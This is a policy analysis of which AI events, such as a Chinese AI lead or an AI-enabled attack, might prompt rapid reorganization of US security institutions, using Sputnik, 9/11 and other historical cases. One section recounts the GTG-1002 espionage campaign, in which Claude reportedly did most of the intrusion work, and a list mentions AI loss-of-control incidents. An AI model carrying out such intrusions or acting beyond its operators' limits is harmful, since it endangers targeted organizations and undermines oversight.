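# What kind of AI event could trigger a rapid reorganization of national security institutions

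## What counts as a trigger and as a rapid reorganization

National security institutions are the bodies through which a government defends the country, gathers intelligence and deals with threats at home. In the United States they include the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House staff who coordinate them. They usually change slowly, but governments have sometimes rebuilt part of them soon after a shock. The United States enacted a law creating NASA, its civilian space agency, less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It enacted a law creating the Department of Homeland Security fourteen months after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. What kind of event involving artificial intelligence, if any, could have a similar effect? The United States is the main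 case, with China, Britain and Australia as occasional comparisons.

One reason to ask what could trigger a reorganization is that light regulation of AI may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course of AI development could well end in human extinction. They describe four futures: an internationally agreed halt, an American national project to build advanced AI first, a standoff in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage, and a continuation of today's light regulation. They know of no credible story in which light regulation is stable, since they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. A halt and a national project would both need institutions that do not yet exist.

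Writers on AI use several overlapping terms for this kind of event. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies by the research group AI Impacts, lists "fire alarm", "trigger event" and "Sputnik moment". It also quotes a definition of "warning shot" that requires the event itself to be a global catastrophe, which is too strict to be useful here. This report uses "warning shot" to mean an event that makes a larger future danger from AI believable without itself being a global catastrophe. A warning shot does not necessarily lead to reorganization, because a government can come to believe in a danger without changing its agencies.

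### Triggers and levels of response

A trigger is an event without which a given reorganization would not have happened, or would have come much later. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. Probably the best indirect evidence is a proposal that stalled for years before the event and passed soon after it. A good example from outside security is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which overcame a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Without such a deadlock, it is hard to rule out that the change was coming anyway.

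A rapid reorganization is the creation of a permanent security body, or a lasting transfer of powers or money between bodies, within about two years of an event. No official standard fixes the period. Two years is the length of one American Congress, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland has looked for the effects of disasters over the same span. He allows in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, that some effects fade quickly and others take much longer. The definition excludes temporary bodies such as the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, which was created within seven months of Pearl Harbor but which President Truman dissolved in 1945.

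Governments answer most shocks with something less than this. It helps to tell apart four levels of response. The American reaction to Sputnik reached all of them, and Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, gives most of the details:

1. Statements and inquiries. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, called for a congressional investigation.
2. Temporary task forces and reversible orders. Eighteen days after the second Soviet launch, President Eisenhower upgraded a scientific advisory committee and moved it into the White House; President Nixon abolished it in 1973. The American task force on AI of 2026 is another response of this kind.
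3. New powers or money for existing bodies. Congress increased the budget of the National Science Foundation by 271% in one year.
4. A permanent body or transfer of authority set in law. The act that created NASA became law on 29 July 1958.

A response at the fourth level counts as a rapid reorganization if it comes within about two years. At the third level, powers or money must move from one body to another and stay there; a bigger budget for the same agency is not enough. NASA is a borderline case of a security body because it is civilian, but it took over the Navy's Vanguard satellite project and the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which clearly counts as a transfer of authority.

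### Windows, focusing events and bureaucratic resistance

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of why some shocks reach the fourth level and others stop at the first. He had interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his account to an earlier "garbage can" model of decision-making, in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should address. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have already worked out. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest groups and the balance of parties in government.

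A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs use it to attach solutions they already favour to that problem. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and intelligence powers within weeks of 9/11, fits this pattern closely. Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many, and perhaps most, of its provisions for years. If Kingdon is right, the proposals already available when an AI shock occurs would matter about as much as the shock itself.

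Kingdon used the phrase "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland defined it more narrowly, as an event that is sudden, rare and harmful (or a sign of harm to come), that affects a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. Because of this timing, people who would rather keep the issue quiet get no head start. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after such an event, organized groups often try either to expand the issue or to contain it. He writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know until afterwards how much attention an event will get.

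Applying this theory to AI requires caution for two reasons. Birkland's *After Disaster* based it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so using it for security shocks goes beyond its original evidence. Birkland has also grown more doubtful of his early claim that an event clarifies a problem's causes and so narrows the debate. He later argued that 9/11 did nearly the opposite in aviation security. The hijackers had carried weapons past checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock, but the debate that followed covered a much wider range of older proposals, from bomb detectors to checks on airport employees. He now argues that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but is not guaranteed to change anything.

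Another political scientist, Amy Zegart, examined in *Flawed by Design* how the Central Intelligence Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council came into being in the 1940s. She concluded that most of those involved were not thinking of broad national concerns. The War, Navy, State and Justice departments wanted to protect their own intelligence services, so they made sure the CIA lacked the legal authority to do its job. Navy opposition crippled the Joint Chiefs. Truman wanted a system that worked, but he could not impose one on the departments, the military and Congress. The flaws lasted, in the Joint Chiefs' case for nearly forty years. The National Security Council is the exception in her account, because later presidents exploited loopholes in the law to remake its staff.

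In a later blog post, *9/11* (2007), Zegart reports measuring this resistance by tracking 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that a dozen unclassified studies made between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 268 led to no action. Agencies fully carried out only 35, and most of those were suggestions to study the problem further. Yet 84% of the recommendations concerned weaknesses that official inquiries also identified after the attacks. This is fairly strong evidence that knowing about a problem is not enough to cause a reorganization.

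An AI shock could well produce a new agency that handles AI badly. That would still count as a rapid reorganization, which only requires a lasting change in who does what. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart asks whether agencies came to fit the threat better, and she finds that the worst deficiencies of American intelligence remained nearly six years after 9/11. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, felt great urgency and had the support of Congress and the White House, but in February 2005 he had to tell Congress that the bureau's new electronic case-file system had cost $170 million and did not work. The creation of the Department of Homeland Security does not really contradict this finding, because a lasting change in who does what need not make agencies fit the threat better.

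### Five features and five past shocks

Birkland's definition supplies the first two of the five features below, and the American experience of Sputnik and 9/11 suggests the others.

- Suddenness means that the event happens, or becomes known, within hours or days. A sudden event need not be unexpected: experts anticipated Sputnik, and Moscow had announced that it would try to launch a satellite.
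- An event is visible if the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, and can grasp what happened without access to secrets.
- Attribution is the judgement, technical or political, of who is responsible. The feature is present when the government publicly holds a rival state or a foreign group responsible.
- A measurable gap is a simple comparison that appears to put the country behind a rival. The second Soviet satellite weighed 1,121 pounds and the first American one 31.
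- Public fear means that many people expect harm to themselves or to the country, which is more than paying attention to the news.

The scores in the table are judgements, and some of them are arguable.

| Event | Sudden | Visible | Foreign adversary blamed | Measurable gap | Public fear | Main law that followed | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | National Security Act, 26 July 1947 | 5 years 7 months |
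| Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949, with the Korean War, from 25 June 1950 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Federal Civil Defense Act, 12 January 1951 | 16 months from the test, under 7 from the invasion |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | National Aeronautics and Space Act, 29 July 1958 | Under 10 months |
| 9/11, 11 September 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Homeland Security Act, 25 November 2002 | 14 months |
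| COVID-19, first US case 20 January 2020 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Act of 29 December 2022, creating a White House pandemic office | 35 months |

The Soviet test counts as only partly visible because the public learned of it from Truman more than three weeks later. It also closed an American lead, which is not quite the same as putting the country behind. For Sputnik, Lehman describes a fear that grew as Soviet successes and American launch failures accumulated, so "partly" seems safer than "yes". DeLeo and colleagues compared the COVID-19 pandemic with Birkland's definition and concluded that the pandemic was rare and harmful but not sudden, that it had no particular location, and that American health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public. Some American politicians blamed China for the pandemic, although the virus's origin was not settled.

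By the two-year standard, Sputnik, 9/11, and the combination of the Soviet test and the Korean War led to rapid reorganizations. The Korean row looks modest only because most of the change was funding for the existing armed services. Congress also responded to COVID-19 with money first. It passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion, but DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in them that changed institutions to prevent another pandemic.

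The five features leave out something important, because Pearl Harbor has exactly the same scores as 9/11 but the wait for a permanent law was nearly five times as long. The world war explains some of the difference, since temporary bodies could do the work while the fighting lasted. Bureaucratic conflict also explains some of it. The act of 1947 ended what *Spying Blind* describes as four years of intense and very public argument about the shape of the military.

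### The selection problem

Scoring a future AI event in the same way would not give a reliable prediction, mainly because of how the five cases were chosen. Sputnik is famous as a trigger because large institutions followed it. A list of famous triggers leaves out the shocks that led to no reorganization, so it can't show how often events with the same features fail to cause one.

There are also only five cases. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, or more if "partly" is an answer, and the cases cover only four because two of the rows are identical. The features also tend to occur together. Pearl Harbor, Korea, Sputnik and 9/11 were all sudden, all had a foreign adversary to blame, and all frightened the public to some degree, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of blame from the effect of fear. COVID-19 was not sudden and had no agreed culprit, so its slow institutional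 result would fit a theory that stressed either suddenness or blame.

The intervals also depend on which law is chosen. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after 9/11, and the Defense Department set up its Advanced Research Projects Agency a few months after Sputnik. Counting from the event to the first new body makes the American government look much faster than the table suggests.

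Some shocks change little. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The bombings were sudden and highly visible, and the same group carried out the September 11 attacks three years later. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo that December, "We are at war." But according to *Spying Blind*, CIA reform still faltered. Unlike the 2001 attacks, the bombings took place abroad, and only twelve of the dead were American. Either difference could explain the weaker response, as could the lower level of public fear that presumably accompanied them.

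In 1994, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was exposed as a spy for Moscow. This case also involved a foreign adversary, but in Zegart's judgement the investigations that followed brought no fundamental change. Having a foreign adversary to blame therefore does not seem to be enough on its own, though a spy case lacks the physical destruction that makes most shocks frightening.

### The rival answers about AI

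- A Chinese lead in AI is the nearest thing to a second Sputnik, since it would combine a foreign rival with a gap that anyone can measure.
- Those who take 9/11 as the model look instead to an AI-enabled attack that kills people or shuts down essential services.
- Theft of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) could give a rival its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever copies them run it, and would show that private companies cannot guard a strategic asset.
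- An AI influence operation against an election would make politicians themselves the victims, which might move them faster than harm to anyone else.
- A dangerous capability shown at home, with no enemy and no damage, might be enough if officials decided that they could not leave such a model in private hands.
- A loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set without a person directing it to, might reveal a danger that no existing agency has the job of handling.
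- Finally, perhaps no single event is enough or needed, and institutions will change as smaller incidents and strategic pressure accumulate, much as American nuclear regulation was already tightening before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

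## The view that a Chinese lead in AI would do it

The case that a Chinese lead in AI would trigger a reorganization rests on the reasons Sputnik shocked Americans, even though it harmed nobody and had no immediate military use. Lehman begins with American expectations. The United States had announced a satellite of its own, and the government was so sure of the Navy's Vanguard rocket that it had told a competing Army team to stop work. When the Soviet Union launched first, American officials played down the achievement, which sounded like sour grapes. A month later the Soviets put a dog into orbit, and in December the first Vanguard blew up on its launch pad, a contrast that television made vivid.

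The military threat was an inference that a country able to put half a ton into orbit could also send a warhead to America. The press soon wrote of a "missile gap". The US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in *Foreign Policy*. The estimates proved wrong, but the missile gap was still a central issue in the 1960 presidential election, so a rival's lead apparently doesn't have to be real to matter politically.

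China reaching a major AI milestone first could also trigger a rapid reorganization. American companies have led so far, and *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping that lead at a congressional hearing in June 2026. This support often reflects military fears. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a House committee in April 2025 that AI systems more intelligent than humans could arrive within a decade, and asked, "What happens if China gets there first?" (*Schmidt Warns Congress*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025).

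In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. One commissioner put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). In Kingdon's terms, the proposal is a solution already in the policy stream, and China reaching an AI milestone first could supply the problem for it to solve.

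### Announcements of a Sputnik moment

Americans have been announcing an AI "Sputnik moment" since at least November 2017. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017) covers a speech in which Schmidt called for a national AI strategy. He expected the United States to stay ahead of China for another five years, after which China would catch up and pass it "extremely quickly". Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, agreed that the country needed a strategy and wanted the highest levels of government to respond as they had after Sputnik. Reporters asked him whether America would make such an effort without an event that frightened voters. He replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind," which is a reason to act early but doesn't show that Congress would.

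Commentators have since applied the term "Sputnik moment" to one Chinese model after another. In late 2024, David Wade, a former chief of staff at the State Department, used it for a DeepSeek reasoning model in *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment*, published in The Hill. Commentators used the term again when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and an opinion article in The Hill called for a swift American response.

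Schmidt and Work came to think that the United States did not need a Sputnik moment to act on AI. By 2019 they were leading the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had set up to study the subject. Their opinion article survives in a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *The US is in danger of losing its global leadership in AI* (2019). In it, they respond to the argument that only a Sputnik moment would rouse the American people and government. "We disagree," they wrote, saying they had found a broad consensus in both parties for acting at once. RealClearPolicy's *US Leadership in AI Not Guaranteed, But Possible* (2020) quotes the article's main warning and names Schmidt and Work as its authors.

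NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) gave another reason to doubt that a surprise would come. AI algorithms were publicly available, not hidden in a secret Manhattan Project, and China had published its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The commission wrote that if the United States lost its advantages, "it will not be because it was caught by surprise."

Their optimism about consensus did not hold up well. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans "have not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect their economy and security. Safra Catz, another member, called the report a "wake-up call" (Defense One, 2021). This is weak evidence against the 2019 article, since people who write recommendations for Congress have good reason to stress how much remains undone.

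### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

The AI event that writers most often credit with mobilizing a state was a Western advance that prompted a Chinese response. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat a South Korean master of the ancient Chinese board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates into English. The plan called for more funding and national coordination, set targets for 2020 and 2025, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

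Two weeks after the plan, CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) described AlphaGo as a second Sputnik, comparing it to the 1957 launch but with China receiving the wake-up call. The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularized the idea in his book *AI Superpowers*, which calls the match against Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment". Lee stresses that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game.

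The timing also weakens the story. Two months is very little time to draft a national plan with targets thirteen years ahead, and some of the planning was older. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a national "China Brain" project in 2015 (The Diplomat, *China's AI Agenda Advances*, 2018). A three-year action plan for AI followed in May 2016, and in May 2017 the science ministry announced it would add "AI 2.0" to its list of research megaprojects. The Diplomat suggests that the first impetus may well have come from private companies, which had invested heavily before the government set any targets. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) makes the same point.

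This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because only Baidu's proposal came before AlphaGo. The May 2016 action plan appeared about two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and the megaproject followed a year later. The match against Ke Jie probably came too late to cause the 2017 plan, but the 2016 match may have sped up work that had already begun.

China might well have produced such a plan without any match, because its government regularly writes long-range plans for technology. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers titled his section "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, also interprets the plan as old-school central planning.

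Even on Lee's account, China did not carry out a rapid reorganization in the sense used here. The plan directed money and attention towards an industry, which is a third-level response at most, and no new security body came with it. AlphaGo posed no physical threat, so if it did influence Beijing, it suggests that wounded prestige can make a government spend money, which is a smaller step than rebuilding its security institutions.

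### How large the gap is

No Chinese model appears to have taken the overall lead by early October 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The *Foreign Policy* essay of October 2026 still puts the best Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a few months behind. Under Schmidt's 2017 forecast, China would have caught up in about 2022.

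The American government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the American leaders. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months.

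CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark questions as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two are equal. CAISI estimates the θ that best fits a model's results across all the tests. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Each 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by about three, so the difference amounts to more than tenfold odds. On individual tests, though, the gap could be very large or absent:

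| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Moving programs between computer languages | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

Someone who cited only the last two tests could argue that China had nearly caught up. CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which developers have less chance to prepare for. CAISI is part of the US government, though, so a sceptic in Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as neutral.

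The American lead looked clearer in cyber operations. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did finish the network attack in one of ten attempts. Earlier Chinese models had not come close to that, and GLM-5.2, the strongest freely downloadable model in June, had reached only step 11 on average.

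The worry continued after these tests. Six days after Kimi K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads. Policy debate of this kind is at most a first-level response.

### A four-month Chinese lead in numbers

The smallest lead that the United States held over China in Epoch AI's data was four months. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month Chinese lead would amount to about 4.7 points.

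A five-point gap is hard to detect even for specialists. Epoch gives GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a score of 152.0, but says the true value could be anywhere from 148.8 to 157.2, a range of more than eight points. The actual American lead at the time was a little easier to detect. DeepSeek's V3.2, released the same month, scored 144.6, and the top of its range was 147.2, below the bottom of GPT-5.2's.

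The conversion between months and points is also rough. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months and by 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because capabilities rise in jumps as new models are released. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure a lag: against the next frontier model above the weaker one, against the next one below it, or between smooth lines fitted to both groups. The results can differ by months. The rate of improvement also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that it rose by 90% in April 2024, so four months would have corresponded to only about half as many points before then.

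In 1958, by contrast, nobody needed an uncertainty range to see that the Soviet satellites were heavier than the American ones.

### What Congress could see

A lead in AI is harder to confirm than a satellite in orbit, and the benchmarks are only one reason. CAISI compares models that developers have released to the public, so either country could have a stronger one that it has not released. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese lead, the public would learn of it when the president chose to tell them, as with the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

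A Chinese lead could also end before Congress held a hearing on it. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and an American company might match a Chinese result in that time. After Sputnik, the United States took almost four months to put a satellite into orbit, and its failed attempts during that time kept the story in the news. A single Chinese first would probably matter much less than a series of them.

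To overcome these difficulties, a demonstration would have to be something that American models had publicly tried and failed to do, and that a member of Congress could grasp in one sentence. A breakthrough in mathematics would be easy to announce, but most people would not see its military significance. A cyber demonstration seems more likely to work. Suppose a Chinese model took control of well-defended test networks that no American model had managed to enter, and CAISI confirmed it. Members could then ask whether the same model could enter a power company or the Pentagon. If the developer published the weights, as Moonshot and DeepSeek often do, American laboratories could check the claim within days. Publishing the weights would therefore make a Chinese lead more visible, but it would also give the United States the same capability.

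China may never provide such a demonstration, because it may not be pursuing the same goal as the United States. Brookings' congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, argues that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government rather than to build artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different course to constraints on their industry as well as to official policy. China already has a more ordinary advantage in price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Cheap models may win customers around the world, but they are not a dramatic demonstration like a rocket launch.

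The surprise may also be wearing off. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, says Washington has long believed that China is catching up, whatever the evaluations show. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that people mistake Chinese ambitions and resources for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds back its AI. She also gives the example of talent. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

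Her argument could support either answer to whether a Chinese first would trigger a reorganization. If politicians already half believe that China is winning, weak evidence of a Chinese first might be enough for them, as weak evidence of a missile gap was in 1960. But Sputnik shocked Americans because they had expected to win. People who have heard for nine years that China is about to pass them may treat a Chinese first as one more warning. The second effect seems somewhat stronger, at least for Congress, which has had the most warnings.

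### Whether American models shocked Beijing

If a rival's lead can make a state reorganize its national security institutions, the American models of 2026 should have alarmed China, which has been behind throughout. There is little public sign that they did. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) cites Chinese experts on the American debate over whether to slow AI development. They thought both sides wanted to contain China and were anxious about Chinese competition. This is suspicion of American motives more than alarm at American models, and it comes from a Russian state outlet, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials think in private.

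China's main recent AI programme, "AI Plus", dates from August 2025, so it cannot be a response to the models of 2026. It sets targets for the use of AI across the economy, including 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. If Beijing does measure success by use, an American lead in models would worry it less than an equal Chinese lead would worry Washington. The Chinese government blocked coverage of a Go match and might also hide its alarm, so the absence of visible shock is only weak evidence that it isn't alarmed.

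### How the trigger scores

- **Suddenness: yes**, if the lead became known through one release or demonstration. A lead that emerged over months of benchmark results would not qualify.
- **Visibility: partly.** The public would hear the claim at once but would depend on experts to confirm it.
- **Attribution to a foreign adversary: yes.** A private company would probably have built the model, but American politicians already speak of such companies' products as China's.
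- **A measurable gap: partly.** There would be numbers, and another set of numbers to dispute them.
- **Public fear: partly at best.** A lead harms nobody directly, so fear would depend on whether people saw a weapon behind it, as they did in 1957.

Sputnik was more visible than a Chinese lead in AI would be, and it revealed a larger gap between the rivals. A Chinese lead could make up some of the difference if it lasted several months and became visible through something like a cyberattack. Otherwise, it is more likely to bring more money for existing programmes than a rapid reorganization.

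## The view that an AI-enabled attack would do it

An AI-enabled attack would have victims and probably a culprit, whereas a Chinese lead in AI would harm nobody directly. The American government has moved fastest after direct harm by an attacker. Congress passed major security laws within weeks of 9/11, while creating NASA after Sputnik took months.

People who take 9/11 as their model add that AI makes such attacks easier to attempt. Suppose that n groups each have an independent chance p of carrying out a disastrous attack in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. AI would therefore raise the danger a lot if it let more groups try, even if it made none of them more skilful. These numbers are only illustrative, and the chances are not really independent, because defenders learn from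 failed attempts.

### Three forms of attack

A cyberattack on infrastructure could affect the most people at once. GovAI has estimated that an AI-enabled attack on the American grid could cut off power to 100 million people and cost $100 billion, assuming a week-long blackout. Snyder quotes this estimate in *Time To Get Prepared*, a newsletter that treats the danger as imminent, but also quotes GovAI's view that smaller attacks are more likely.

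A biological attack would probably frighten people more, and fear could spread far beyond the victims, as it did after the anthrax letters of 2001. But officials might not recognize it as an attack. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials at first suspected careless food handlers, and the crime was exposed about a year later, after an accusation by the commune's own leader. Health agencies would handle an outbreak that looked natural, and COVID-19 suggests that any new institution would be slow to form.

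A military strike that depended on AI would have the clearest culprit. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and its security service said AI helped guide some of them. Five days later President Trump ordered a federal task force on drones, although his staff had probably begun drafting the order earlier. The order covered drones whether or not AI guided them. A similar strike on American forces could mean war, and the Korean War suggests that much of the response would be money for the armed services.

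### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented AI-enabled attack is a case of spying. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found hackers using its coding product to break into organizations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

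Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a network and deciding what to take from it. Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing of dangerous capabilities, later told Congress that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager.

The percentage depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was about 4%. Elsewhere Anthropic puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", without explaining how it measured effort. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

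Security researchers objected mainly to the lack of evidence. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognize the same intruder. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that the company had played down the human role in the attack, perhaps as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour.

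These objections weaken the 80–90% figure more than the claim that the campaign took place. According to the transcript of the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group and had shared technical indicators privately with partners. Outsiders could not check either statement, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes Claude for cyber defence.

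Congress reacted quickly but not strongly. On 26 November 2025, about two weeks after the disclosure, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic and two other companies to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Two subcommittees held the hearing on 17 December. Andy Ogles, one of the chairmen, said, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed" (IAPP, *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*).

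The proposals at the hearing were more modest than that. Graham wanted Congress to write CAISI's model testing into law and expand it, and he wanted better channels for sharing threat information. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, asked for a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information. He also attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and his colleague James Walkinshaw criticized cuts to the government's technical staff. This is much what Kingdon would predict, since members used the campaign to argue for causes they already had. None of them had a new security agency ready to propose. The hearing was a first-level response, and no new body or transfer of authority appears to have followed from GTG-1002 in the next year.

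### SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Salt Typhoon

Three earlier cyber incidents did more harm than GTG-1002, and none of them led to a rapid reorganization either.

| Incident | Harm | Attribution | Response | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, public from December 2020 | Spies entered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Russia's foreign intelligence service, formally named in April 2021 | Sanctions, an executive order, a review board, $650 million for the federal cyber agency | 3 (money) |
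| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | The company shut a major fuel pipeline for five days; shortages and panic buying in the Southeast | DarkSide, a criminal group apparently based in Russia, named within three days | The first binding cyber rules for pipelines; a law on reporting incidents, March 2022 | 3 (powers) |
| Salt Typhoon, public from autumn 2024 | Spies entered at least nine American telecommunications companies and obtained call records and some conversations | China, publicly named in November 2024 | Sanctions, an inquiry, a ruling on network security, about $3 billion to replace Chinese equipment | 3 (money) |

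SolarWinds did not trigger the creation of the Office of the National Cyber Director, a permanent office established by a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, less than three weeks after the hack became public. A commission had proposed the office in March 2020, and both chambers of Congress had passed the text by 11 December, two days before the disclosure. Congress had to override a presidential veto after the disclosure, but it did so with majorities much like the earlier ones.

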